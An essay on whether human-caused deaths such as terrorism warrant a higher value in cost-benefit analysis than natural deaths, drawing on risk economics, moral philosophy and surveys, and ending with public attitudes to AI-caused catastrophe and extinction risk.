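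The London and Orlando attacks killed almost the same number of people, but the estimated indirect cost was 90 times higher in London, where the bombers attacked public transport and frightened away passengers, tourists and shoppers. In Orlando, indirect harm added about 14% to the cost of the lives lost, almost the same proportion as for the bathtub drownings.

These figures are rough. Mueller and Stewart assumed $1 million of grief for each drowning, because about half the victims are babies and small children whose parents have left them alone for a moment. For the bombings, they list lost business but not relatives' grief. Even so, the indirect harm seems to depend mostly on what an event disrupts, and much less on whether somebody intended it.

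An accident can have the same effect. Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* (2002) describes how a third of British rail travellers switched to the roads after a fatal train crash at Hatfield in 2000, although the roads were more than ten times as dangerous. By one estimate, the extra traffic killed five people in the first thirty days. Natural hazards can cause even more disruption. An earthquake can close a city's port and roads for months, and aftershocks keep survivors afraid. Indirect harm is therefore a reason to spend more on preventing deaths from a bomb on the underground than from a remote landslide, but also more on preventing deaths from an urban earthquake than from a shooting.

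Terrorism might also damage trust in a way that natural hazards don't. Fox quotes the columnist Janan Ganesh, who says that deaths in bathrooms could multiply by 50 without threatening civil order, but deaths from terrorism could not. Mueller and Stewart reply that 88% of Americans were satisfied with their safety from physical harm before September 2001, and that the figure rose slightly afterwards. Domestic overnight leisure trips also rose, from 337.1 million in 2000 to 354.0 million in 2002.

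This is good evidence that one terrible attack does not make a society collapse, but it is weaker evidence against Ganesh's argument, which was about a fiftyfold increase that Americans have never experienced. Leisure travel might also have grown faster without the attacks.

### Should governments pay to reduce fear?

Geltzer and Easterly (2017), both former counterterrorism officials, argue in *More Die in Bathtubs Than in Terrorism* that governments should spend more on terrorism because people naturally fear it more. This argument justifies only spending that reduces fear. Mueller and Stewart note that the United States has spent well over $1 trillion extra on domestic security since 2001, yet many Americans still say they feel no safer from terrorism than before the September 11 attacks.

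Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes including fear directly in cost-benefit analysis. Regulators already price a day of headache, coughing or nausea using surveys of what people would pay to avoid one. Adler would price a day of fear the same way. Analysts would then multiply this standard price by the number of "fear-days" they predict a regulation would prevent.

Suppose that barriers at a town's railway station would spare each of 20,000 commuters five days of fear a year, and that people would pay $15 to avoid each such day. With these invented numbers, the barriers would prevent 100,000 days of fear a year, a benefit worth $1.5 million in addition to any lives they save. If soldiers at the entrance made commuters more anxious, the extra days of fear would count against posting them.

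The same price applies to the fear of families who lie awake in heavy rain below an unstable hillside. Adler's method therefore favours whichever hazard frightens more people for longer, whatever its cause. It also shows when there are cheaper ways to reduce fear than preventing deaths. Fox mentions a study of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing in which people who followed the coverage for six or more hours a day reported more acute stress than people directly exposed to the bombing. Anxious people may simply watch more news, but if the coverage caused some of that stress, calmer reporting might prevent many fear-days at almost no cost.

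Fear is unpleasant whether or not it is justified, so somebody who cares only about outcomes has no reason to ignore it, even if a government that pays to calm unfounded fears may seem to reward panic. They should only ask whether information would remove the fear more cheaply than barriers would.

### Does stopping one attack prevent others?

Foiling a bomb plot and imprisoning the plotters may deter some other would-be bombers, whereas draining a hillside prevents landslides only on that hillside. This deterrent effect is a reason to favour measures against deliberate harm and, to a lesser extent, negligence, since a quarry owner who expects to pay for a landslide will blast more carefully. It is not a reason to favour preventing blameless accidents over natural deaths.

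Prisons and lawsuits deter people more directly than most safety spending does. Such spending can even weaken deterrence. If a town pays to anchor a slope that a quarry has cracked, the quarry's owner avoids the bill and has less reason to take care next time.

A measure that deters people prevents more deaths, but deterrence doesn't make each death worse. If stopping a bomb that would kill ten people also has a 20% chance of discouraging a second bomb of the same size, the measure saves twelve lives on average. The analyst should count twelve deaths at the ordinary value rather than ten at a higher one.

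### What if attackers adapt?

If a town removes the barriers from its station because nobody has ever attacked it, someone may choose to attack it because the barriers are gone. Landslides involve no such choice, even if the town stops draining a hillside. Past deaths can therefore understate the danger of cutting security, which is the critics' strongest point in the bathtub dispute.

But adaptation also makes security less effective, because a bomber who finds barriers at one station can go to another, whereas draining a hillside to prevent a landslide protects the people below without putting others at risk in the same way. (Natural hazards can also move, as when a levee pushes floodwater onto the opposite bank, but attackers deliberately look for other victims.) Protection is still worthwhile if it diverts attackers to less deadly targets. If extra security leads a terrorist to shoot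 five people instead of destroying an airliner with 200 on board, it has saved 195 lives. Arrests have an advantage over barriers because they remove the attacker.

Mueller and Stewart use terrorists' ability to adapt as evidence against their critics. If security had merely driven many determined terrorists away from airports and military bases, those terrorists should often have struck easy targets such as shopping centres, trains and crowds, but they have rarely done so. Mueller and Stewart conclude that terrorism is rare mainly because there are few terrorists.

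Mueller and Stewart also examined 124 Islamist plots against targets in the United States between the 2001 attacks and the end of 2017, 97 of which the authorities stopped. They think most of the plotters were too inept to have done much, and that without the arrests terrorists might have killed 12 or 18 people a year instead of six. Officials often claim to have foiled other plots in secret, but Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist who had access to the intelligence, says he saw no significant ones.

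The argument from easy targets is persuasive about shootings and simple bombs, but less so about attacks like those of 2001, because no undefended target offers a similar chance to kill thousands. A group capable of such an attack might have given up after airlines strengthened cockpit doors, and we couldn't tell that from a count of small attacks on shopping centres.

### Do past death tolls understate the risk?

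Some hazards kill few people in most years but a great many in occasional years, a distribution statisticians call "fat-tailed". Baruch Fischhoff, a risk researcher whom Fox interviewed, said that "people who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong".

Suppose a hazard kills ten people in an ordinary year, and each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster that kills 20,000 more. The expected toll is 110 deaths a year (10 + 20,000/200). But there is a 78% chance that fifty years will pass without the disaster, and an analyst who relied on records from those years would expect only ten deaths a year. The error is the same whether the hazard is a terrorist group or a geological fault.

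Mueller and Stewart reply that tornado deaths can vary twentyfold from one year to the next without preventing sensible analysis. This only partly answers the critics, who worry about an event much bigger than any on record. But earthquakes carry the same risk. The 1976 Tangshan earthquake took more years of life than fifty years of terrorist attacks worldwide, so anyone who gives extra weight to rare extremes should also spend more on preventing earthquake deaths.

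Geologists can study the traces that ancient earthquakes left in the ground. Nobody has a comparable record for terrorism, and groups and weapons change quickly. Estimates for terrorism are therefore less certain, but they can be too high as well as too low. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of eleven years without an explosion was only 9%. None happened in the next eleven years, so his figure was probably much too high. But eleven years without an explosion were likely at a risk of either 1% or 0.1% a year, so they hardly help to choose between those two estimates.

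### Is it cheaper to stop harm at its human source?

The extra spending is sometimes justified because the human-caused deaths are cheaper to prevent. If a quarry's blasting threatens to bring down a slope, ordering the quarry to stop might cost $1 million, while anchoring a naturally unstable slope of the same size might cost $10 million. Even if the town values all lives equally, it should deal with the quarry first because the same money saves more people there.

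In other cases, the natural hazard is cheaper to reduce. Lightning rods and flood warnings cost little, whereas many human sources of danger are activities people value. Mueller and Stewart point out that a speed limit of 13 miles an hour for private cars would save a huge number of lives, but the public would reject it at once.

Banning bathtubs would deprive people of something useful, while getting rid of terrorists would not. But lightning and disease provide no benefit either, so this argument favours action against them as much as against terrorism. It also doesn't apply to grab bars, which could make bathtubs safer without making them less useful.

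### Which deaths are bad deaths?

In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) tried to separate good reasons for giving some deaths extra weight from confused ones. He cites evidence that people will pay extra to avoid deaths that are especially dreaded, uncontrollable, involuntary or unfairly distributed. These attitudes help explain why the public demands regulation, but he argues that some of them rest on selective attention and confusion, and so cannot justify current policies.

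He thinks people are confused about control and involuntariness in particular. Hardly any risk is wholly beyond a person's control or wholly involuntary, so what matters is how much a person would have to give up to avoid it. A commuter could escape the risk of a station bombing by changing jobs, and a family could escape the risk of a landslide by moving house. On this view, there is no useful answer to which of them "chose" the risk, but it matters that one might have to give up much more than the other to avoid it.

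Sunstein concludes that three kinds of death deserve special attention:

- deaths that impose high costs on other people, as when a rail crash drives passengers onto more dangerous roads
- deaths that follow unusual pain and suffering
- deaths that add to an unfair distribution of risk, for example because a hazard falls mainly on the poor.

None of the three depends on whether a human caused the death. A bomb may kill instantly, while someone trapped by an earthquake may suffer for days. A factory may poison a poor neighbourhood, but floods may also hit poor people hardest, because the cheapest land in a city may be the land that floods. Sunstein's test supports a premium for some human-caused deaths and some natural ones, and an analyst has to look at each hazard to find out which.

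### How to split up a premium of 2

Suppose people in a survey say they would pay $20 million to prevent one death in a bombing and $10 million to prevent one in a landslide. In follow-up questions, they say how much of each sum is for preventing fear and disruption, and how much is for discouraging later attacks. The numbers in this example are invented, and no survey described so far has divided the premium this way.

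| Per death prevented | Bombing | Landslide |
|---|---|---|
| Total willingness to pay | $20 million | $10 million |
| Part for indirect harm | $5 million | $1 million |
| Part for deterrence | $3 million | $0 |
| Remainder | $12 million | $9 million |

An analyst has to subtract the indirect harm of both the bombing and the landslide, which leaves a ratio of 12/9, or 1.33. Subtracting only the bombing's indirect harm would give 12/10, or 1.2, and understate the effect of the cause.

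Even 1.33 might overstate the effect, because it includes every influence that the follow-up questions missed. Some respondents may have imagined a more painful death in the bombing, or thought that the people under the hill should have moved. Someone who cares only about outcomes would accept the first reason if the bombing deaths really were more painful, but would give no weight to a preference based solely on the fact that somebody planted the bomb.

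### How to avoid counting the same harm twice

Suppose that barriers at the station would prevent ten deaths, and that an analyst values each at the survey's $20 million, for a benefit of $200 million. She adds $50 million because a bombing would also frighten commuters and close shops, and $30 million because the barriers would deter other attackers, which brings her total to $280 million.

But respondents had already included $5 million per death for indirect harm and $3 million for deterrence. Over ten deaths, these are the same $50 million and $30 million, so she has counted both twice. She could correct this by using the $200 million alone, or by valuing the deaths at $12 million each and adding the other two sums separately, which also gives $200 million. If the barriers cost $240 million, the mistake would make them seem worth building even though their cost exceeds their benefits.

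If she decided that the cause of a death shouldn't matter in itself, she would value each death at $9 million, the same as for the landslide. The total would then be $170 million ($90 million + $50 million + $30 million).

The overlap is harder to find in practice. Robinson and colleagues suggested doubling the value of preventing a terrorism death, partly because people dread terrorism. An analyst who doubled that value and then added Adler's fear-days would probably count some fear twice. But if survey respondents never thought about lost ticket sales or cancelled holidays, the analyst should add those losses. Researchers could settle this by telling respondents which losses to leave out, or by asking them afterwards which losses they had considered.

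Using the ordinary value of a statistical life and adding the other harms separately avoids most of this problem. It also reflects the differences between attacks much better than doubling the value of a life does. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, doubling would add about $400 million for the London bombings, less than a tenth of their indirect harm, and $370 million for the Orlando shooting, more than seven times its indirect harm.

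## Does wrongdoing itself make a death more important to prevent?

Suppose a landslide will kill all 100 people in one remote village tonight, and a gang will shoot dead all 100 people in another. A rescue team can evacuate only one village. Nobody in either village knows what is coming, and the deaths would be equally quick. The gang members will die in a car crash tomorrow whatever the team does, so saving their victims would not prevent or deter any later attack. The outside world will never learn how the villagers died, so neither event would spread more fear.

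Somebody who cares only about how many people live should have no preference between the villages. Anyone who thinks the team should go to the village facing the gang must believe that wrongdoing matters apart from its effects. If that belief is right, it could justify whatever premium remains after accounting for fear, disruption and deterrence.

### Is it worse to be murdered than buried?

One argument for saving the murder victims is that they would suffer a wrong as well as a death. The argument assumes that being wronged is bad for a person, even apart from any pain or loss, and that when two people's losses would otherwise be equal, rescuers should help the one who would also be wronged.

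The first premise is hard to deny, and the second is plausible. Most people would object to a friend secretly reading their letters, even if nothing came of it and they never found out. But the people under the hill could reject the third. Each of them would lose the rest of her life, just as a murder victim would, and needs the team just as much. It seems strange for the team to leave her to die on the grounds that nobody wanted to kill her.

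A defender of the argument can answer that her claim is as strong as ever, and that the others have a second harm to avoid. The size of the premium then depends on how bad that second harm is, which people can test on themselves. Suppose a woman has to move to one of two towns. In the first, her risk of being murdered is 10 in 100,000 a year. In the second, she has the same risk of dying in a landslide instead. She might well choose the second town. But if being murdered is twice as bad for her as dying in a landslide, she should be willing to live there until the landslide risk reaches 20 in 100,000. Presumably hardly anyone would double their risk of dying just to avoid being killed by someone else, if the deaths were equally quick and neither risk worried them. The wrong to the victim can therefore support a small premium, but probably not a large one.

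### Is wrongdoing bad even if it is no worse for the victim?

A murder might make the world worse than a natural death would, even if it is no worse for the person who dies. On this view, wrongdoing is bad in itself and people should prevent bad things when they can, so they have an extra reason to evacuate the village facing the gang rather than the other village.

The last of these premises is doubtful. If the team evacuates the village in time, the gang will still have armed itself, driven there and tried to kill 100 people. The evacuation prevents the deaths but much less of the wrongdoing. Someone who wants less wrongdoing should prefer measures that stop murder attempts, such as persuading a recruit to leave the gang, over measures that only shield the victims. Barriers at a railway station do little to reduce wrongdoing unless they deter the bomber.

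Perhaps a successful murder is a graver wrong than a failed attempt, so the team would still prevent some wrongdoing. But suppose the team could either save one person from a landslide or stop 100 people from secretly attempting murders that were certain to fail. If it should save the one person, then wrongdoing alone matters very little compared with a life.

### Does terrorism add a further wrong?

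Terrorism might still involve a worse wrong than other murders. In *Is Terrorism Morally Distinctive?* (2006), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler looked for what sets it apart, and Berkey (2025) sets out and criticises his account in *Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness*. In Scheffler's standard cases, attackers use violence against civilians to frighten other people, and they intend that fear to destabilise or degrade the social order, or at least to raise the prospect of it.

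Terrorists kill some people to frighten others, and use that fear to change politics. Scheffler says they treat the people they kill as "means to a means". He thinks this gives terrorism a different "moral anatomy" from other violence against civilians, but he does not claim that it makes terrorism worse.

Berkey points out that other criminals also use one person to frighten another, such as a businessman who kidnaps a rival's child to make her close her firm. He therefore adds that terrorists have a political aim. But he also imagines a group that falsely claims to have killed citizens who died naturally, and threatens to kill more unless the government changes a policy. This group uses the dead as terrorists do, but hasn't killed anyone.

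If a group planned to claim falsely that it had caused the landslide, the people under the hill would also become means to a means. But if the claim would cause no extra fear, it would be odd for the rescue team to give them priority for that reason.

Other accounts do not justify the premium either. Matthew Noah Smith, whom Berkey also discusses, thinks terrorism is especially objectionable because it threatens shared rules of war and the trust that sustains them. An analyst can count that indirect harm separately. E-International Relations' *War and Terrorism* accepts that the worst thing about terrorism is deliberate violence against the innocent, but notes that this may not be unique to terrorism.

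Berkey suggests that terrorist acts may be no worse than otherwise similar acts, but that they reveal something especially bad about the people who commit them. That could be a reason to condemn a terrorist more harshly, or to expect him to attack again, but not to think that his victims need rescue more.

### Should bystanders want fewer killings?

Many people believe it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to stop five others from being murdered. This belief doesn't show that a killing is a far worse event than an accidental death, or that rescuers should give priority to preventing it. If killings were just terrible events to minimise, it would be right to kill the one person, because one killing is fewer than five. The prohibition must therefore rest on something other than how bad killings are as events.

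*Agent-Neutral Deontology* (Dougherty 2013) describes the usual account, on which each person has a special concern with making sure that she herself does not kill. Philosophers call such a rule agent-relative. It gives members of the gang an overwhelming reason not to shoot, but it gives the rescue team no reason to prefer preventing shootings to preventing landslides, because the team isn't going to shoot anyone.

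Kieran Setiya challenged this account in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018). He argues that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, then in general you should not want other people to do so either. If a man could stop five murders by committing one himself, a bystander should hope that he doesn't, even though that means five killings instead of one. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) illustrates the appeal of this view with a bystander who shouts "Push!" at someone who could save five people by pushing a man off a footbridge. When that person tells the bystander to do it himself, he refuses because it would be wrong.

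The title of Setiya's paper refers to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Chappell explains in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) that Setiya defines them as people who believe that you should bring about the outcome you ought to prefer, and that everyone ought to prefer the same outcome. Someone who believes both can still refuse to kill one person to save five, if everyone ought to prefer that nobody kills in such cases. Chappell thinks this is a poor definition.

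Setiya's bystanders care about more than their own conduct, but they object especially to killing one person as a way of saving others. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* describes the parallel view about promises. On that view, people should minimise the promises broken to prevent other broken promises, and give this aim priority over minimising broken promises in general. The gang is not trying to save anyone, so the bystanders' special objection does not support a premium for preventing its killings. Chappell, in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), reads Setiya as holding that a killing in general is roughly as bad as an accidental death. If so, bystanders should not let more people die in landslides so that fewer die in killings.

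Chappell argues in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) that Setiya's bystanders care too little about the people whom a wrongful killing would save. Numbers make his argument easier to follow. If each ordinary murder scores −1 and the man does nothing, five people are murdered and the score is −5. Setiya's bystander thinks it would be worse for him to kill a sixth person and save the five, so that outcome must score below −5. If he kills the sixth person but fails to save the five, the outcome cannot be worse than six ordinary murders, which score −6, because his motive was better than an ordinary murderer's. Saving the five therefore improves the outcome by less than one point, but five lives ought to be worth far more than that.

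Setiya answers that when five people will die unless someone wrongly kills to save them, "the damage has been done", and the killing only adds another victim. Chappell replies that this makes it almost pointless to save the five. A commenter on one of Chappell's posts defends Setiya's view by denying that the badness of an outcome is a simple function of the badness of its parts. Cox and Hammerton (2021) argue in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* that Setiya's proposal fails to capture some features of the prohibitions it is supposed to explain.

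Chappell's argument is a serious problem for Setiya if we accept that preferences between outcomes have sizes we can compare. But the rescue team doesn't need to settle the dispute, because it can evacuate either village without killing anyone. A strict rule against committing murder does not imply that onlookers should pay more to prevent a murder than an accidental death, whether we follow the usual account, Setiya's or Chappell's.

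### Is a state more than a bystander?

A state might owe people protection from murderers that an independent rescue team does not. States forbid their citizens to raise private armies or punish their attackers, and so take over the job of protecting people from each other. Anyone who takes over a job from other people owes it to them to do it. Nobody has taken over the job of draining hillsides to prevent landslides in the same way. People threatened by murderers therefore have a claim on the state beyond its general duty to help people in danger.

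A duty to protect someone can outweigh the chance to prevent more harm to others. One reader of *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* gives the example of a hired bodyguard, who should protect her client even if she could prevent significantly more harm to a bystander. If the state has a similar duty to protect everyone from violence, perhaps it should save 100 people from a gang rather than 150 from a landslide.

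But the bodyguard has no special duty to the bystander, while the state governs both villages. It taxes the people under the hill and may decide where they can build. A household can't stabilise a mountainside by itself, so the villagers depend on the state for that as much as they do for policing. The argument shows that a state must provide a police force, but not that it should pay more to save the next life from murder than from a landslide.

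A state has a better reason to treat a hazard differently when it has licensed that hazard. Suppose a ministry allows a quarry to blast under a village, collects royalties, and ignores a report that the slope is cracking. The ministry has helped create the danger and profited from it, and people who endanger others have a stronger duty to protect them than onlookers do. If the ministry could save either 100 people threatened by the quarry or 100 people threatened by a natural slope, it should save those threatened by the quarry.

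However, the strength of this reason does not depend on how culpable whoever caused the deaths is. The gang is much more to blame than the quarry, but the ministry had nothing to do with the gang. The ministry's responsibility supports a premium for preventing industrial accidents it allowed, and that premium could be larger than any premium for preventing terrorism. This reason also applies only if the ministry was careless. Every state licenses driving, but few people would say that the state wrongs everyone who dies on a well-designed road.

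Responsibility is also more useful for deciding who should pay for prevention than for deciding how much to spend. If the ministry makes the quarry's operator pay to anchor its slope, it can still spend its own money on the natural slope.

### Do blame and shame justify what Britain spends on trains?

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff explains high spending on rail safety by suggesting that ordinary citizens may feel they share their government's responsibility. *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (Wolff, 2006) reports that about six passengers a year died in British train accidents over the previous decade, while about 3,500 people a year died on the roads. When researchers asked around 1,000 people how many passengers died in rail accidents each year, the average answer was 99, even excluding the most extreme guesses.

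Britain had recently spent about £585 million on equipment that makes trains less likely to collide after passing a red light, at £5 million to £20 million per life saved. A more advanced system, Automatic Train Protection, would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million for each passenger's life saved. The official value of preventing a death was a little over £1 million.

Critics call it irrational to spend more on preventing human-caused deaths, because the money could save more people elsewhere. Wolff replies that this follows only if saving lives is the sole aim of safety policy. Risk analysts normally consider a hazard's severity and likelihood, and he wants them to consider its cause as well. A house fire can be caused by a rodent gnawing through a wire, an electrician's careless work, or an arsonist. The deaths are equally gruesome, but a society might choose to prevent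 the arson first, even if that saves fewer people.

Wolff distinguishes four kinds of culpable behaviour. Malice is acting with the aim of harming people or putting them at risk. Recklessness is knowing that an action could cause harm and not taking proper account of that risk. Negligence is failing to consider a reasonably foreseeable risk. Incompetence is assessing the risk properly and choosing suitable precautions, but failing to carry them out.

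He suggests two reasons people might want to tackle malice first. They may be outraged by it, or they may dislike the uncertainty that malicious people create, since nobody can predict what an arsonist will do. He notes that killer sharks in shallow water create similar uncertainty, though nobody blames them.

Blame can raise safety spending even when it has little to do with risk. Wolff compares a train that derails because of faulty track maintenance with one that derails because a car burst a tyre and skidded through a fence onto the line. The two crashes may be equally deadly and likely, but people will blame the railway much more for the first. A rail company has good commercial reasons to spend heavily on preventing accidents that would be its own fault. It also can't spend the money on improving the country's roads instead. Safety regulators are in a similar position, because they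 want few deaths in the industries they oversee and cannot tell firms to give their safety budgets to hospitals.

After the Hatfield crash, passengers switched from trains to the roads. Sunstein attributed this to an exaggerated fear of trains. Wolff thinks they were responding sensibly to the chaos that followed when the industry imposed speed restrictions across the network. If he is right, the extra road deaths resulted from the industry's extreme caution rather than from passengers' panic.

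Shame extends these motives to the public. People can feel ashamed of an event if they identify with whoever is at fault, as fans are ashamed when hooligans follow their national team. After a train crash, citizens may be ashamed that their country still relies on a driver to notice a light and a bell, or that they voted for a government that allowed it. Wolff doesn't measure how common this feeling is, so shame is a plausible but untested explanation of rail spending.

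He takes no view on whether blame and shame justify the spending. Automatic Train Protection would save about 36 passengers for £3.6 billion, or £100 million per life, so blame and shame would have to justify almost all of it. If there were enough road schemes that could save a life for £1 million, the same money would save 3,600 people, and avoiding embarrassment about the trains is a poor reason to save 3,564 fewer.

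Shame also depends on an earlier judgment about fault. A country should be ashamed of a crash only if it ought to have done more to prevent it, so shame can't be the reason it ought to have done more. An analyst could still count misplaced shame as a harm, like unfounded fear, but publicising how safe the trains are might reduce it more cheaply. Wolff warns that public information rarely changes attitudes much. Even so, it would need to achieve only a little to be better value than spending £100 million per life saved.

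His model also gives no reason to favour either of the two villages. Wolff says the cause of a hazard matters to safety policy only when it arouses reactions such as fear, blame or shame. Hardly anybody will know about the gang, so it will arouse almost none of these reactions.

### Do survey answers follow culpability?

If wrongdoing makes a death more important to prevent, people should value preventing natural deaths and blameless accidents equally, preventing deaths from negligence more, and preventing murder most. The table compares this prediction with survey results.

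| Comparison | Ratio if culpability matters | Ratio people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism / natural disasters | Above 1 | Almost 2 |
| Terrorism / traffic accidents | Above 1 | About 1 |
| Mass shootings / other gun homicides | 1 | About 1 |
| Mass shootings / international terrorism | 1 | Above 1 |
| Hazardous plant accidents / drowning (dread only) | Above 1 | 0.8 |
| Fires / drowning in Sweden | Above 1, if others often cause the fires | About 1 |
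| Railway's failure / adult victim's irresponsibility | Above 1 | Above 1 |

The comparison between terrorism and natural disasters fits the principle that wrongdoing makes a death more important to prevent, as does the British finding that people dread murder more than any other cause of death. But people value preventing terrorism and traffic deaths almost equally, which counts against the principle. The results for hazardous plants and Swedish fires also count against it, because both should have ranked above drowning if people followed the principle.

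A passenger who dies because the railway failed has been wronged, while a man hit by a train while walking along the track usually has not. The rail result therefore seems to be better evidence that wrongdoing matters, but the smaller difference for child victims suggests that respondents were mostly reacting to the victim's own fault. Some may also have thought that the railway should have fenced children out, which would make it partly culpable.

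None of the surveys varied culpability step by step while keeping the manner of death the same, so other differences between these hazards could be hiding an effect of culpability. Wolff's house fires would allow a better test. Researchers could ask people to choose between preventing fires caused by rodents, careless electricians and arsonists, with the same homes and number of deaths in each case. If people placed a higher value only on preventing arson, that would suggest they care about malice and not about blame in general.

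The principle also applies to some floods. If people drown because a contractor built a levee badly, they have been wronged, so preventing such deaths should receive the premium for negligence. Budgets for natural disasters therefore include money for preventing wrongs. Viscusi's survey also included negligence in its natural disaster category, because it used Hurricane Katrina as an example and badly built flood walls failed in New Orleans. Either respondents ignored that negligence, which counts against the principle, or they took it into account and might have given even less weight to a purely natural disaster.

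A government deciding where to strengthen levees may not know which ones a contractor built badly. To apply the premium, it would have to guess how many future deaths would be somebody's fault, even though strengthening a levee saves the same people whether or not anyone is at fault.

### Does it matter if the judgment comes from anger?

In the oil-spill experiments, people's feelings accounted for their harsher view of human-caused harm, and other experiments found that people exaggerate the damage from intentional acts. Someone could use these results to dismiss the premium entirely, arguing that people favour preventing murders because murder makes them angry, and that they would be just as angry if preventing murders were no more important than preventing other deaths. Their preference would then be no evidence that it is more important.

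The second premise assumes too much. If wrongdoing does matter, anger may be how people notice it, just as disgust at rotten meat alerts them to a real danger. Besides the premium, the argument would also discredit people's belief that murder is wrong, which is tied to emotion too, and perhaps their belief that every life counts equally.

We should ask what people's anger responds to. If they are angrier about a murder because they overestimate the number of victims, they are mistaken, and the extra value they place on preventing it should disappear once they learn the true number. If they are angrier because the murder was on television, they are responding to publicity rather than wrongdoing. But suppose someone knows all the facts, including that fear and deterrence are the same in both cases, and still thinks the rescue team should go to the village threatened by a gang rather than the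 one threatened by a natural disaster. That person has not obviously made a mistake.

Anger may help people notice a wrong, but they can't tell from their anger whether preventing one murder is worth as much as preventing 1.1 landslide deaths or two. So if the premium on preventing human-caused deaths comes from emotion, that is a better reason to doubt its size than to deny that there should be one.

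### How many landslide deaths is a murder worth?

It is easier to see how much the wrong would have to matter if the village under the hill is larger. Suppose being murdered is as bad as dying in a landslide, plus something extra for the wrong. If 100 people face the gang and N people are under the hill, the team should save the 100 only if the wrong in each murder is more than N/100 − 1 times as bad as a landslide death.

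| People under the hill | Extra deaths if the team saves the 100 murder victims | How bad each wrong must be to justify this |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Worse than nothing |
| 101 | 1 | More than 1% as bad as a death |
| 150 | 50 | More than 50% as bad as a death |
| 200 | 100 | Worse than a death |

To use wrongdoing as a tie-breaker, as in the first row, we need only believe that it matters a little, either to the victim or in itself. If wrongdoing doubles the importance of preventing a death, the team should save the 100 murder victims even when there are 150 people under the hill, and the choices are equal only when there are 200. We can pair 100 of those 150 people with the murder victims, so that one person in each pair dies whichever village the team evacuates. The other 50 die only if the team goes to the village facing the gang. The team would have to tell them that sparing 100 people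 a wrong, on top of saving their lives, was worth more than 50 other lives.

Favouring murder victims only to break ties would still leave the people under the hill with no chance of rescue, whereas a coin toss would give everyone a 50% chance. Someone who thinks equal claims deserve equal chances could reasonably prefer the coin, even if she agrees that murder is slightly worse.

A tie-breaker would also have almost no effect on public budgets. Estimates of the cost per life saved can be wrong by a factor of ten, so governments will hardly ever know that two programmes are within 1% of each other. Giving wrongful deaths double weight would change more decisions, but the case for it depends on who is paying. A chemical company that has poisoned 100 people should arguably treat them before it treats 150 strangers with a natural disease, because it owes its victims a remedy, whereas a charity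 that had no part in the poisoning should treat the 150.

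## How does the public react to deaths and disasters caused by AI?

Most people seem to hold companies responsible for the harm their AI systems do, much as they would after an industrial accident, but many also blame the AI itself. No survey appears to have measured whether people would pay more to prevent a death from AI than a natural death.

AI makes the line between human-caused and natural deaths harder to draw. If a terrorist uses an AI system to plan an attack, the deaths are plainly human-caused. But an AI system might also kill people in a way that its makers neither wanted nor expected. The public could blame those deaths on a company's negligence, see them as more like deaths from an earthquake, or blame the AI itself.

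### What would people pay to prevent an AI catastrophe?

The closest evidence is about human extinction from any cause. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk. The median answer was 11%, while the median guess for what the world spends now was 2%.

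Respondents were allocating the world's money rather than their own, so the 11% doesn't measure willingness to pay. Converting it into a value per life would also require knowing how much they expected the spending to reduce the risk.

People's answers also depend on whether they have to make trade-offs. Of the same 185 people, 62.7% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It came ahead of only transport and car crashes.

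That average must combine many people who ranked extinction near the top with many who ranked it near the bottom. The standard deviation of the ranks was 2.73, whereas it would have been about 2.3 if they had been spread evenly from first to eighth.

An earlier survey found more support for funding work to prevent human extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether it was more important to fund this work or other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers favoured preventing extinction. People may find it easier to favour preventing extinction over "other areas" in general than to rank it above health care in a list.

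Probability has little influence on these priorities. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. In a later experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants chose between extinction and current issues on a scale from −3 to +3, the average rose only from 0.54 to 0.64, which was not a statistically significant difference. In another experiment with 568 people, teaching some of them to multiply an event's probability by its consequences didn't change their priorities either.

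Surveys about AI have mostly asked whether people agree with a statement. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Respondents could agree without paying anything, and "alongside" does not specify which of the three risks deserves the most money. Of those who explained why they disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Their objection is about probability, so they might still pay a lot to prevent an AI catastrophe if they thought one was coming.

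Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to motivate people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This is a reason to doubt that people would pay for protection from AI in proportion to the number of lives at stake, although someone who won't join a campaign might still accept a tax to fund that protection.

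*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* calculates willingness to pay from the value policymakers already put on a statistical life, rather than from a survey. That value is the same for every cause of death, so the calculation can't show whether people would pay more to prevent deaths caused by AI than deaths from other causes.

### Do people care more about extinction than about the deaths?

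Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the comparison, thought going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from zero to 80%. Many academics who work on reducing extinction risk agree, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction. The public mostly disagrees. Among Britons who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% thought going from 80% to 100% was the worse change. The figure was 19% for Americans and 37% for Oxford students.

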